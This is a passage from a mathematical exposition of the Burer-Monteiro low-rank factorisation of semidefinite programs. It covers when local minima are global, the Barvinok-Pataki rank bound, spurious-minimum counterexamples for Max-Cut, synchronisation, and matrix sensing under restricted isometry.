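Suppose $R$ is a local minimum of the factored Max-Cut program and its last column is zero. For any vector $w$, put $\sqrt\varepsilon\,w_i$ in the last column of row $i$ and multiply the rest of the row by $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon w_i^2}$. All rows keep length one. The entry $X_{ij}$ of the product changes, to first order in $\varepsilon$, by

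$$\varepsilon\left[w_iw_j - \tfrac12(w_i^2+w_j^2)X_{ij}\right].$$

Summing against the cost matrix $C$, the objective $\langle C,X\rangle$ changes by $\varepsilon\,w^\top S w$, where $S$ is $C$ with $(CX)_{ii}$ subtracted from its $i$-th diagonal entry. Since $R$ is a local minimum, $w^\top S w \ge 0$ for every $w$. Now take any feasible $Z$. Its diagonal entries are all one, so

$$\langle C,Z\rangle = \langle S,Z\rangle + \sum_i (CX)_{ii} = \langle S,Z\rangle + \langle C,X\rangle \ge \langle C,X\rangle,$$

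and $X$ solves the full semidefinite program.

*Low-rank optimization for semidefinite convex problems* (Journée, Bach and colleagues, 2008) proves the corresponding result for any differentiable convex objective and constraints $\langle A_i,X\rangle = b_i$ with $A_iA_j = 0$ whenever $i \ne j$. The Max-Cut constraints have this form, and so does a single constraint that fixes the trace. Lagrange multipliers $\mu_i$ replace the numbers $(CX)_{ii}$, and $S = \nabla g(X) - \sum_i\mu_iA_i$ replaces the gradient. The condition on the $A_i$ gives a formula for the multipliers. When the $b_i$ are nonzero, it also makes the matrices $A_iR$ linearly independent, which guarantees that the multipliers exist.

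### How the result developed

The argument begins with Burer and Monteiro's 2005 paper, whose algorithm minimises a sequence of unconstrained functions, each equal to the objective plus a penalty for violating the constraints. The paper considers a bounded sequence of factors $R_k$ that comes closer and closer to satisfying the constraints, with the gradients of these functions tending to zero and no negative curvature in the limit. If every $R_k$ also has linearly dependent columns, then every limit point of $R_kR_k^\top$ solves the semidefinite program. The proof rotates the last column of $R_k$ to zero and perturbs it by an arbitrary vector, as in the arguments above.

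Burer and Monteiro acknowledged that nothing in their algorithm forced the columns of $R$ to be dependent. They closed this gap by adding the term $\mu_k\det(R^\top R)$, which is zero exactly when the columns are dependent, with a weight $\mu_k$ that shrinks to zero. With enough columns, every local minimum of the modified function is rank-deficient. They left the term out of their computations because they knew no quick and numerically stable way to compute its derivative, and the algorithm converged without it.

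Two papers from 2008 proved a version of this statement for single points instead of sequences. Journée and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in 2010, covered convex objectives with linear constraints. Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, proved the unconstrained version for a local minimum of $g(UU^\top)$ with $g$ convex and twice differentiable. They wanted to learn sparse dictionaries, which express each data point as a combination of a few learned patterns. With their result, the user doesn't need to know the rank of the solution in advance, and can start with a few columns and add more if the local minimum has full rank.

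Bach and colleagues also credit the 2005 paper with the stronger result that spurious local minima disappear once the factor has more columns than the rank of a solution. Burer and Monteiro did not prove this. Their argument applies only when the columns of the point itself are linearly dependent, and the optimisation can still stop at a point with independent columns even when the factor has more columns than the solution requires.

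The early versions depend on rotation, so they could not handle penalties on individual columns directly. Applying them to a sparse or non-negative factorisation meant using $\Omega(UV^\top)$ as the penalty, and $\Omega$ is defined by a non-convex minimisation that is usually intractable. Haeffele, Vidal and Eric Young studied such penalties in a 2014 conference paper on image processing and gave conditions under which a local minimum for the factors yields a global one for the product. In 2015 Haeffele and Vidal replaced $\Omega(UV^\top)$ with the sum $\sum_i\theta(u_i,v_i)$, which a solver can compute. Since rotation no longer preserves the objective, they required a zero column instead of dependent columns and derived the missing equality by rescaling. Their theorem also covers tensors and some neural networks. The 2017 paper gives the matrix version stated above.

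### Non-differentiable losses

The remaining hypothesis is that the loss has a gradient. The theorem allows kinks in the column penalty, as in $\|v\|_1^2$, but not in a convex function of the product. A small example shows that the difference is real. For a positive semidefinite $2\times2$ matrix $M$ with entries $m_{11}$, $m_{12}$ and $m_{22}$, let

$$H(M) = -\operatorname{tr}M + 10\big(|m_{11}-m_{22}| + |m_{12}|\big) + \tfrac12\|M\|_F^2.$$

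Every term is convex. With a single column $R = (x,y)^\top$, the matrix $RR^\top$ has diagonal entries $x^2$ and $y^2$ and off-diagonal entry $xy$. Let $s = x^2+y^2$, which is the trace and also the Frobenius norm of $RR^\top$. Since $(x^2-y^2)^2 + (2xy)^2 = s^2$, the sum $|x^2-y^2| + 2|xy|$ is at least $s$, and so $|x^2-y^2|+|xy| \ge s/2$. Therefore

$$H(RR^\top) \ge -s + 5s + \tfrac12s^2 = 4s + \tfrac12 s^2,$$

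which is positive unless $R = 0$. The zero factor is a strict local minimum with value 0, and its only column is zero. At the identity matrix the two absolute values vanish and $H(I) = -2 + 0 + 1 = -1$. So a local minimum with a zero column is not global here.

The proof fails where it adds up rank-one directions. From zero, $H$ rises at the rate $-1+10 = 9$ towards $e_1e_1^\top$, where $e_1 = (1,0)^\top$, and at the same rate towards $e_2e_2^\top$. If $H$ were differentiable at zero, it would rise at the rate 18 towards their sum, the identity. Instead it falls at the rate 2, because the two terms in $|m_{11}-m_{22}|$ cancel.

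Extra zero columns do not necessarily make a local minimum global. For $n\times n$ matrices, we can replace the absolute values with $c\,\|M - \tfrac{\operatorname{tr}M}{n}I\|_F$, which is $c$ times the distance from $M$ to the multiples of the identity. A nonzero positive semidefinite matrix with trace $s$ and rank at most $n-1$ is at least $s/\sqrt{n(n-1)}$ away from those multiples. If $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{n(n-1)}$, the zero factor is a strict local minimum for every number of columns up to $n-1$, but the objective is $-n/2$ at the identity. With $n = 100$ and $c = 100$, the zero factor with 99 columns is a local minimum with value 0, while the global minimum is at most $-50$.

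These examples show that a proposition in the 2017 paper is false as printed. As a step towards their main theorem, Haeffele and Vidal consider a convex function of $\Gamma\Gamma^\top$ that is the sum of a twice differentiable part with compact level sets and a possibly non-differentiable part. They state that every rank-deficient local minimum is global, and they credit the 2014 paper without repeating a proof. The function $H$ meets these conditions, with $-\operatorname{tr}M + \tfrac12\|M\|_F^2$ as the smooth part, but it has a rank-deficient local minimum that is not global. Rank deficiency is therefore not a reliable test of optimality when the objective is not differentiable in $\Gamma\Gamma^\top$.

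The main theorem stands, since its proof does not use the proposition. It avoids the problem by applying the nonsmooth penalty column by column. Suppose the penalty $10(|x^2-y^2|+|xy|)$ applies to each column $(x,y)^\top$ of $R$ separately. This is a valid penalty of degree 2. The identity now has a penalty of at least 10 however it is factored, because the penalties of separate columns cannot cancel, and its total objective value is at least $-2+10+1 = 9$. The zero factor is now the global minimum, as the theorem requires.

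The same failure occurs when the hard constraints $m_{11} = m_{22}$ and $m_{12} = 0$ replace the kinks. With one column, the zero factor is the only feasible point. These constraints violate the condition $A_iA_j = 0$ that Journée and colleagues impose. At the zero factor, every choice of multipliers satisfies $SR = 0$, but none makes $S$ positive semidefinite, because the trace of $S$ is always $-2$.

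In applications, kinks in the product usually come from measuring errors by their absolute values, $\sum_{ij}|X_{ij}-Y_{ij}|$, or from bounding the entries of $X$. An easy substitute for absolute errors is the Huber loss, obtained by minimising $\tfrac12(y-x-q)^2 + \gamma|q|$ over $q$. It is quadratic for small errors, linear for large ones, and differentiable in $x$. This is the robust principal component analysis loss applied to one entry. The kink is in $q$, which the method does not factor, so the theorem applies.

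## How many columns a semidefinite program needs

The user has to choose the number of columns $r$ before running the solver, whereas the guarantee for rank-deficient factors helps only once the solver has stopped. Too few columns can exclude every solution or leave a spurious local minimum, and too many cancel the memory saving. For a semidefinite program with $k$ constraints, about $\sqrt{2k}$ columns are enough for almost every cost matrix, and some families of problems need only a few.

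### Some solution has low rank

Let $X$ be a solution of rank $r$, and write $X = RR^\top$, where $R$ has $r$ linearly independent columns. Take a symmetric $r\times r$ matrix $T$ and move along

$$X(t) = R(I+tT)R^\top.$$

For small $t$ of either sign, $I+tT$ is positive semidefinite, and so is $X(t)$. $X(t)$ still satisfies the constraints if $\langle A_i, RTR^\top\rangle = 0$ for every $i$. These are $k$ linear equations in the $r(r+1)/2$ distinct entries of $T$, so they have a nonzero solution whenever $r(r+1)/2 > k$.

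The objective $\langle C,X(t)\rangle$ is linear in $t$. Since $X$ is optimal and both directions are feasible, the slope must be zero, and every feasible $X(t)$ is a solution too. Replace $T$ by $-T$ if necessary, so that $T$ has a negative eigenvalue, and increase $t$ until the smallest eigenvalue of $I+tT$ reaches zero. The solution at that point has lower rank than $X$. Repeating the step until no nonzero $T$ is guaranteed leaves a solution of rank $r^*$ with

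$$\frac{r^*(r^*+1)}{2} \le k, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad r^* \le \frac{\sqrt{8k+1}-1}{2}.$$

Barvinok (1995) and Pataki (1998) proved this bound, now named after them. It holds whenever a solution exists, which is guaranteed when the feasible set is nonempty, closed and bounded.

The Max-Cut program for a triangle attains the bound. Here $k = 3$, so $r^* \le 2$. The objective is the sum of the pairwise inner products of three unit vectors. Its minimum is $-\tfrac32$, reached only when the vectors are at 120 degrees to each other, which takes two dimensions. With one column the vectors are $\pm1$, and the smallest sum is $-1$.

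### Why almost every cost matrix is safe

A solver may fail to find a solution even when the factorisation has enough columns to represent one. Burer and Monteiro studied this problem in 2005 using the same dimension count. Suppose $R$ is a local minimum of the factored problem with independent columns, and $r(r+1)/2 > k$. Then there is again a nonzero $T$ that keeps $X(t)$ feasible, and the objective must be constant along $X(t)$, because otherwise it would decrease in one of the two directions. The feasible matrices of the form $R(I+T)R^\top$ form a face of the feasible set, like an edge or a side of a cube. Burer and Monteiro concluded that a local minimum is global unless it lies on a face of positive dimension where the objective is constant.

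Moving along the flat face to its edge, where the columns become dependent, may not remove the exception. The objective stays constant along the way, but the point at the edge need not be a local minimum, so the guarantee for rank-deficient factors may not apply there. Burer and Monteiro left open how often this happens.

Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira (2018), in *Deterministic Guarantees for Burer-Monteiro Factorizations of Smooth Semidefinite Programs*, settled the question for almost every cost matrix. They require the constraints to be smooth, meaning that the matrices $A_1R,\dots,A_kR$ are linearly independent at every feasible $R$. A weaker version of the condition allows redundant constraints. Max-Cut satisfies the condition because the only nonzero row of $A_iR$ is row $i$ of $R$, which has length one. The condition fails whenever the zero factor is feasible.

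Under this condition, if $r(r+1)/2 > k$, then for almost every symmetric matrix $C$, every second-order stationary point $R$ is a global minimum and $RR^\top$ solves the semidefinite program. The exceptions have measure zero, so a cost matrix drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one.

The proof counts the cost matrices that allow a stationary point with independent columns. At a stationary point there are multipliers $\mu_i$ for which $S = C - \sum_i \mu_iA_i$ satisfies $SR = 0$. If the $r$ columns of $R$ are independent, the kernel of $S$ has dimension at least $r$. Choosing a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix with a kernel of dimension $r$ means choosing the kernel, which takes $r(n-r)$ numbers, and a symmetric matrix on its complement, which takes $(n-r)(n-r+1)/2$. The total is

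$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} - \frac{r(r+1)}{2},$$

and larger kernels leave even less freedom. Since $C = S + \sum_i\mu_iA_i$, the multipliers add at most $k$ dimensions. If $r(r+1)/2 > k$, the result is still smaller than $n(n+1)/2$, the dimension of the space in which $C$ lives. For every $C$ outside this thin set, all stationary points have dependent columns, and the theorem on rank-deficient factors makes the second-order ones global.

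With two nodes and $r = 2$, if a stationary $R$ has independent columns, then $S = 0$ and $C$ must be diagonal. The diagonal matrices form only a plane in the three-dimensional space of symmetric $2\times2$ matrices.

The theorem does not cover any particular instance of Max-Cut on an unweighted graph, because for a given $n$ there are only finitely many such graphs and their cost matrices together have measure zero. Adding a small random symmetric matrix $E$ to $C$ avoids this problem. Every feasible $X$ has trace $n$, so the objective changes by at most $n$ times the largest singular value of $E$, and an optimal solution of the perturbed program is within twice that amount of the original optimum.

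### Max-Cut with 1,000 nodes

When $n = k = 1{,}000$, some solution has rank at most 44, because $44\cdot45/2 = 990$ is below 1,000 and $45\cdot46/2 = 1{,}035$ is above it. For the same reason, the theorem of Boumal and colleagues applies when $r \ge 45$.

Waldspurger and Waters (2019), in *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization*, lowered the requirement slightly, to $r(r+1)/2 + r > k$, which admits $r = 44$. They start from another result of Boumal and colleagues, that a spurious second-order stationary point must lie on a face of dimension at least $r(r+1)/2 - k + r$, and that the objective must be constant on that face. At $r = 44$ the face has at least 34 dimensions. Waldspurger and Waters show that this condition also restricts the cost matrices that have such points to a set of measure zero.

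Below that threshold the guarantee fails, even when the semidefinite program has a unique solution of rank one. For every $r$ with $r(r+1)/2 + r \le n$, Waldspurger and Waters construct a set of Max-Cut cost matrices of positive measure for which the program has such a solution but the factored problem has a spurious local minimum. With 1,000 nodes this covers every $r$ up to 43, since $946 + 43 = 989$.

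Their inequality comes from another dimension count. Let $xx^\top$ be the solution and $R$ the spurious point, with $S$ as above. Because $SR = 0$, $x^\top Sx$ equals $\langle C,xx^\top\rangle - \langle C,RR^\top\rangle$, which is negative. Moving $R$ in a direction $RK + xw^\top$, where $K$ is any $r\times r$ matrix and $w$ any vector of length $r$, gives curvature $2\|w\|^2x^\top Sx$. If the constraints allow such a move with $w \ne 0$, $R$ is therefore a saddle point. The moves have $r^2 + r$ dimensions, of which $r(r-1)/2$ are rotations that leave the product unchanged. To hold $R$ in place, the $k$ linear constraints have to block the other $r(r+1)/2 + r$, which requires $k \ge r(r+1)/2 + r$.

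Once one such cost matrix exists, small changes to it leave the solution at rank one and shift the spurious point only slightly. The bad set therefore has positive measure, though it may still be small. In the numerical work that Waldspurger and Waters cite, solvers typically succeed as soon as $r$ is slightly larger than the rank of the solution.

The exceptions above the threshold are real as well. O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound*, prove that for every $n \ge 4$ and every $r$ from 2 to $n/2$, some Max-Cut cost matrix gives a spurious local minimum. The smallest case has four nodes and two columns, so each node is a point on a circle. Let the cost be 1 between nodes 1 and 3 and between nodes 2 and 4, and 2 between all other pairs, with ones on the diagonal. If $s_1$ is the sum of the unit vectors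 of nodes 1 and 3, and $s_2$ the sum for nodes 2 and 4, the objective is

$$\|s_1\|^2 + \|s_2\|^2 + 4\,s_1\cdot s_2.$$

The minimum is $-8$, with nodes 1 and 3 together at one point and nodes 2 and 4 at the opposite one. If nodes 1 and 3 are instead at the two ends of a diameter and nodes 2 and 4 are at the ends of the perpendicular diameter, then $s_1$, the sum of nodes 1 and 3, and $s_2$, the sum of nodes 2 and 4, are both zero, and the objective is 0. The sum of two nearly opposite unit vectors is nearly perpendicular to both, so after any small movement of the nodes, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are still close to perpendicular to each other. As long as the angle between them stays between 60 and 120 degrees, the objective is at least $\|s_1\|^2+\|s_2\|^2-2\|s_1\|\|s_2\| \ge 0$, so this configuration is a spurious local minimum.

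The point is also an example of the exception that Burer and Monteiro had to allow. Rotating one diameter relative to the other leaves the objective unchanged, so the point lies on a face where the objective is constant. Once the diameters are less than 60 degrees apart, the objective can fall below zero if the points in each pair move so that they are no longer opposite each other. Adding a small objective term between nodes 1 and 2 makes the objective vary along the face, and the original point is no longer stationary.

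For larger $n$, O'Carroll and colleagues place pairs of opposite nodes on $n/2$ perpendicular axes. For $n \ge 8$, $r = n/2$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2 > n$, so these examples lie above the Barvinok-Pataki bound. For $r < n/2$, they place only $2r$ nodes this way and give the remaining nodes zero cost.

A guarantee for every cost matrix therefore needs more than $n/2$ columns, and Boumal and colleagues had already shown that this is enough. If $R$ has $r$ independent columns, it also has $r$ independent rows, and the length constraints on those rows remove at least $r$ dimensions from the face. The face therefore has dimension at most $r(r+1)/2 - r$. A spurious point requires a face of dimension at least $r(r+1)/2 - n + r$, so it can exist only if $2r \le n$.

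| Columns for $n = 1{,}000$ | Does the factored problem avoid spurious local minima? |
|---|---|
| 2 to 43 | Not for a set of cost matrices of positive measure, even with a rank-one solution |
| 44 to 500 | For almost every cost matrix, with some exceptions |
| 501 or more | For every cost matrix |

For 1,000 nodes, a guarantee that covers every cost matrix needs 501 columns, which removes the memory saving, because the factor then has 501,000 entries and the full symmetric matrix has only 500,500 distinct ones. The generic guarantee needs 45 columns, or 45,000 entries. Its saving grows with $n$, and for 100,000 nodes it needs 447 columns, which take less than 1 per cent of the memory of the full matrix.

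Programs with few constraints need fewer columns. The requirements below all come from Boumal and colleagues. The last row is Orthogonal-Cut, which generalises Max-Cut by requiring the $d\times d$ diagonal blocks of $X$ to equal the identity.

| Quadratic problem behind the program | $k$ | Almost every cost matrix | Every cost matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic form on one sphere (smallest eigenvalue) | 1 | $r \ge 2$ | $r \ge 1$ |
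| Quadratic with a linear term on one sphere | 2 | $r \ge 2$ | $r \ge 2$ |
| Quadratic form on $q$ spheres | $q$ | $r(r+1)/2 > q$ | $r \ge q$ |
| Max-Cut | $n$ | $r(r+1)/2 > n$ | $r > n/2$ |
| Orthogonal-Cut | $n(d+1)/2$ | $r(r+1)/2 > n(d+1)/2$ | $r > \frac{d+1}{d+3}\,n$ |

The same count, with the number of training examples in place of $k$, returns in "Fine-tuning large models with low-rank updates".

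### Approximate points and polynomial time

A solver stops after finitely many steps, at a point that satisfies the second-order conditions only approximately. This matters because a set of measure zero can still pass very close to a given cost matrix. Boumal and colleagues proved that approximate stationary points are approximately optimal, but only for $r = n+1$, which saves no memory.

Cifuentes and Moitra (2019), in *Polynomial time guarantees for the Burer-Monteiro method*, proved the first polynomial-time guarantee. They add random noise of size $\sigma$ to the cost matrix and require $r(r+1)/2 > (1+\eta)k$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$. With high probability, a suitable second-order method then reaches an approximately optimal solution in a number of iterations polynomial in $n$ and $1/\sigma$. For $k = 1{,}000$, a margin of $\eta = 0.05$ raises the required number of columns from 45 to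 46. The proof surrounds the set of bad cost matrices with a thin tube, inside which approximate stationary points may be spurious, and bounds the probability that the noisy cost matrix lands in the tube. An earlier analysis by Pumir, Jelassi and Boumal (2018) needed more columns as the noise shrank, whereas in Cifuentes and Moitra's result only the number of iterations grows.

The guarantee assumes a compact, smooth feasible set and a starting point that nearly satisfies the constraints. For Max-Cut, any matrix with its rows rescaled to length one is such a starting point. In general, finding a feasible $R$ means solving a system of quadratic equations, which is NP-hard. Cifuentes and Moitra avoid this problem by perturbing the constraints as well and minimising the squared constraint violation over $R$, again in polynomial time. *On the Burer-Monteiro method for general semidefinite programs*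 (Cifuentes, 2019) instead keeps the cost matrix fixed and assumes generic constraints, and it also covers programs with inequality constraints.

### Synchronisation needs far fewer columns

All these results treat the cost matrix as arbitrary, but in many applications it comes from data with a simple structure. One example is synchronisation, the task of recovering $n$ unknown labels, angles or rotations from noisy comparisons between pairs. Waldspurger's examples include aligning the clocks of servers in a network and cryo-electron microscopy, where the unknowns are rotations in three dimensions.

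With labels $x_i = \pm1$, the comparison of $i$ and $j$ is a noisy version of $x_ix_j$. If $B$ is the matrix of comparisons, the usual relaxation is the Max-Cut program with $C = -B$. When the noise is moderate, the unique solution of this program is the rank-one matrix $xx^\top$. The program still has $n$ constraints, so the generic theorem requires about $\sqrt{2n}$ columns.

Rakoto Endor and Waldspurger (2024), in *Benign landscape for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of MaxCut-type semidefinite programs*, replace the number of constraints with a condition number. Let $L$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $x_i(Bx)_i$, minus $B$. This is the matrix $S$ of the earlier proofs, evaluated at the solution, and $Lx = 0$. Suppose that $L$ is positive semidefinite with second-smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_2 > 0$ and largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$. If

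$$r > \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_2},$$

every second-order stationary point is global. Without noise $B = xx^\top$ and $L = nI - xx^\top$, whose nonzero eigenvalues all equal $n$, so the ratio is 1 and two columns are enough for any $n$.

The condition cannot be weakened in general. For every $r \ge 2$, Rakoto Endor and Waldspurger construct cost matrices with a ratio of exactly $r$ and a spurious second-order stationary point. Their theorem also implies that the bad matrices of Waldspurger and Waters all have a ratio of at least $r$.

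A user cannot compute the ratio beforehand, because it depends on the unknown $x$, but can estimate it from a model of the noise. Suppose each comparison is $x_ix_j$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The semidefinite program recovers the labels when $\sigma$ is below about $\sqrt{n/(2\log n)}$, and above that threshold no algorithm is likely to succeed. For large $n$, the factored problem with $r$ columns has no spurious second-order stationary points, with high probability, when $\sigma$ is below $(r-1)/(r+1)$ times the threshold. This guarantee therefore holds up to a third of the threshold with two columns and up to 82 per cent of it with ten.

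If the comparisons are instead exact signs, each flipped independently with some probability, the formula for $n = 1{,}000$ allows about 32 per cent wrong signs with two columns and 43 per cent with ten. These are large-$n$ results, so the figures for 1,000 labels are only a rough guide. Rakoto Endor and Waldspurger report that a later preprint by McRae (2025) rescales $L$ and removes the remaining gap to the full program.

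When $r = 2$, gradient descent on the factored problem describes the Kuramoto model from physics, a system of $n$ coupled oscillators, each a point moving on a circle. If all the points coincide in the solution, a ratio below 2 ensures that the oscillators synchronise from almost every starting position, even if some pairs repel each other.

Rotations are harder because the unknowns are $d\times d$ orthogonal matrices and the solution has rank $d$. *Improved Global Landscape Guarantees for Low-rank Factorization in Synchronization* (Ling, 2026) extends the proof to this case. Here $L$ has $d$ zero eigenvalues, and the ratio is of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero one. The table gives the thresholds below which Ling's theorem rules out spurious second-order stationary points.

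| Columns $r$ | Labels ($d=1$) | Plane rotations ($d=2$) | Rotations in space ($d=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.11 | none |
| 4 | 4 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.85 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.21 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.71 | 2.41 |

For 1,000 rotations in three dimensions, the program has 6,000 constraints and the generic theorem requires 110 columns. Six are enough if the ratio is below 1.47. Four are enough in principle, but only if the ratio is below 1.01, which allows almost no noise.

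These thresholds are probably not the best possible. Ling gives counterexamples with a ratio of $2r/(d+1)$, which is 5 for $d = 3$ and $r = 10$, and conjectures that every smaller ratio is safe. For $d = 1$, the formula gives the known value $r$.

Random measurements of a low-rank matrix also reduce the number of columns needed, for a different reason (see "Recovering a low-rank matrix with few or no spare columns").

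### Cost matrices with small rank-width

*Simple Cuts, Simple Landscape* (Wu, 2026) gives a condition for Max-Cut programs that depends only on the cost matrix, so a user can check it before solving. The condition uses the matrix's rank-width. Any split of the nodes into two groups gives a block of the matrix whose rows belong to one group and whose columns belong to the other. If this block has rank $q$, the groups affect each other only through $q$ weighted sums of their vectors. The splits used to define rank-width come from a tree whose leaves are the $n$ nodes and whose inner vertices have at most three neighbours. Removing any edge of the tree splits the leaves into two groups. The width of the tree is the largest rank among the resulting blocks, and the rank-width of the matrix is the smallest width over all such trees.

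Wu proves that if $r$ is at least twice the rank-width, every non-flat second-order stationary point of the factored problem is global, regardless of the number of nodes. If the cost matrix is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank $q$, every block has rank at most $q$, so $2q$ columns are enough. If the nodes lie in a line and only those at most three places apart interact, a tree that adds the nodes one by one has width at most 3, so six columns are enough. For 1,000 nodes, the generic theorem gives 45. Any tree gives an upper bound on the rank-width, so the user only has to find a tree of small width.

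A stationary point is flat if rotating the nodes' vectors at different steady speeds can change some of their inner products while the objective stays constant. Wu's theorem excludes flat points, and the four-node example of O'Carroll and colleagues shows why it must. All costs between the pair $\{1,3\}$ and the pair $\{2,4\}$ equal 2, so that block has rank one and the rank-width is 1. Two columns therefore meet Wu's requirement, but a spurious local minimum still exists. At this minimum, the two vectors in each pair point in opposite directions, and it is flat because one pair can rotate relative to the other without changing the objective.

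When $r$ is strictly larger than twice the rank-width $q$, the result follows from the theorem on rank-deficient factors. Consider a split of the nodes along an edge of the tree. The pull of one group on the vectors of the other spans at most $q$ dimensions. If the first group spanned more than $q$ dimensions and a vector in the second had a component outside the span of this pull, the second group could rotate against the first without changing the objective, and the point would be flat. So at a non-flat point, at least one side of every split spans at most $q$ dimensions. If both sides of some split span at most $q$ dimensions, all the vectors together span at most $2q$. Otherwise, following each edge towards the side that spans more dimensions leads to a vertex of the tree with three branches, each of which spans at most $q$ dimensions and lies in the span of the other two, so the total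 is again at most $2q$. In both cases the total is less than $r$, so the columns of the factor are linearly dependent and the point is globally optimal. The boundary case $r = 2q$ needs a longer argument, in which Wu compares the objective at the stationary point with its value at any other feasible point, working up the tree.

The theorem doesn't help with dense, unstructured cost matrices. Every tree in the definition of rank-width has an edge with at least a third of the leaves on each side, and in a generic matrix the corresponding block has full rank. The rank-width is then at least $n/3$, so the theorem requires at least $2n/3$ columns, more than the $n/2$ above which every cost matrix is safe. Adding random noise to every entry of the cost matrix removes the exceptions to the generic theorem, but for the same reason it also makes a small rank-width large.

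## Recovering a low-rank matrix with few or no spare columns

If the factor has exactly $r^*$ columns, every factor of a rank-$r^*$ solution has independent columns, so no column can be zero, even after a rotation. The zero-column theorem still rules out spurious local minima with dependent columns, because any such minimum would be a solution of rank below $r^*$. It does not apply to local minima with independent columns, which now include the solution itself. The constraint-counting argument does not help either, because it requires about $\sqrt{2k}$ columns however small $r^*$ is.

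Guarantees for this case assume that the data make the loss behave, at least on low-rank matrices, much like the squared distance to the solution. The factored form of that squared distance has no spurious local minima.

### Matrix sensing and restricted isometry

Matrix sensing is the task of recovering an unknown matrix $X^*$ of rank $r^*$ from $k$ numbers $b_i = \langle A_i, X^*\rangle$, where the user knows the matrices $A_i$. Matrix completion is the special case in which each $A_i$ has a single nonzero entry, so that each measurement reads one entry of $X^*$. Write $\mathcal A(X)$ for the vector with entries $\langle A_i,X\rangle/\sqrt k$. For positive semidefinite $X^*$, the factored problem is

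$$\min_R\ f(R) = \tfrac12\|\mathcal A(RR^\top - X^*)\|^2,$$

which the user can compute because $\mathcal A(X^*)$ is just the data, rescaled.

When $k$ is smaller than the number of entries, some nonzero matrices have all their measurements equal to zero. Recovery is still possible if none of these matrices has low rank. The restricted isometry property, which Recht and colleagues introduced, is a quantitative version of this condition. It holds at rank $q$ with constant $\delta < 1$ if

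$$(1-\delta)\|X\|_F^2 \le \|\mathcal A(X)\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|X\|_F^2 \quad\text{for every } X \text{ of rank at most } q.$$

This property means that the measurements nearly preserve the length of low-rank matrices. The relevant rank is usually $q = 2r$, because the difference of two matrices of rank $r$ can have rank $2r$. If the property holds at that rank, two different matrices of rank $r$ cannot give the same data.

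Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (2016), in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*, note that matrices $A_i$ with independent standard normal entries have this property with high probability once $k$ is of order $nr/\delta^2$. Up to a constant, that is the number of free parameters in an $n\times n$ matrix of rank $r$. Anyone who designs the measurements can therefore draw them at random and rely on the theorem. The property is harder to confirm when the measurements are already fixed. A single low-rank matrix whose measured length is badly wrong disproves it, but a search that finds no such matrix does not prove that it holds, because the property covers infinitely many matrices.

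### Negative curvature towards the true factor

Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that if the property holds at rank $2r$ with $\delta < 1/5$, and $r \ge r^*$, then every local minimum $R$ satisfies $RR^\top = X^*$. The proof uses the curvature of $f$ in the direction of the true factor. Since that factor is unique only up to rotation, we first choose the best rotation. The argument below follows the form that Ge, Jin and Zheng used in 2017 to treat several low-rank problems together.

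Let $R$ be a stationary point. Take a factor $R^*$ of $X^*$ with $r$ columns, padded with zero columns if necessary, and rotate it to be as close as possible to $R$. Then $R^{*\top}R$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Put $\Delta = R - R^*$ and $E = RR^\top - X^*$. Expanding $R^* = R-\Delta$ gives $R\Delta^\top + \Delta R^\top = E + \Delta\Delta^\top$, so along the line through $R$ and $R^*$

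$$f(R+t\Delta) = \tfrac12\left\|\mathcal A(E) + t\,\mathcal A(E+\Delta\Delta^\top) + t^2\mathcal A(\Delta\Delta^\top)\right\|^2.$$

The coefficient of $t$ is zero at a stationary point, so $\langle\mathcal A(E),\mathcal A(\Delta\Delta^\top)\rangle = -\|\mathcal A(E)\|^2$. With this substitution the coefficient of $t^2$ becomes

$$\tfrac12\left(\|\mathcal A(\Delta\Delta^\top)\|^2 - 3\|\mathcal A(E)\|^2\right).$$

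It remains to compare $\Delta\Delta^\top$ with $E$. Because of the rotation, all the matrices in the following identity are symmetric where they need to be:

$$\|E\|_F^2 = \tfrac12\|\Delta^\top\Delta\|_F^2 + \tfrac12\|\Delta^\top\Delta + 2R^{*\top}\Delta\|_F^2 + 2\operatorname{tr}(R^{*\top}R\,\Delta^\top\Delta).$$

The last term is non-negative, so $\|\Delta\Delta^\top\|_F^2 \le 2\|E\|_F^2$. Restricted isometry then bounds the coefficient of $t^2$ by

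$$\tfrac12\big(2(1+\delta) - 3(1-\delta)\big)\|E\|_F^2 = \tfrac12(5\delta-1)\|E\|_F^2,$$

which is negative whenever $\delta < 1/5$ and $E \ne 0$. Every stationary point other than a solution is therefore a saddle point or a maximum, and the line towards the nearest copy of the true factor leads downhill.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues obtain the same constant differently. They use the zero gradient to show that the part of $E$ inside the column space of $R$ is at most $\delta\|E\|_F$, then test the curvature one column of $\Delta$ at a time. With $\delta < 1/10$, they also show that, for the average squared error, the Hessian at each wrong stationary point has an eigenvalue of at most $-\tfrac45\sigma_r(X^*)$, where $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th largest singular value. This margin lets a suitable form of stochastic gradient descent escape saddle points in polynomial time. The margin is zero when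 $r > r^*$, which is related to the slow convergence described in "Getting an algorithm to a local minimum".

Their simulations with $100\times100$ matrices of rank 1 to 20 agree with the theory. Gradient descent began to succeed at about $k = 2nr$ Gaussian measurements, and it did as well from a random start as from one computed by singular value decomposition. For rank 10 this is about 2,000 measurements, for which the counting bound would require 63 columns instead of 10.

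### How uneven the measurements can be

The same result holds for losses other than squared error. Let $\ell$ be a convex loss whose second derivative along every direction $E$ is between $\mu\|E\|_F^2$ and $L\|E\|_F^2$. The condition number of the loss is $L/\mu$. For squared error, it corresponds to a restricted isometry constant $\delta = (L-\mu)/(L+\mu)$, so $\delta < 1/5$ means $L/\mu < 3/2$.

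A $2\times2$ example shows what goes wrong when the condition number is large. Let $X^* = \operatorname{diag}(1,0)$ and

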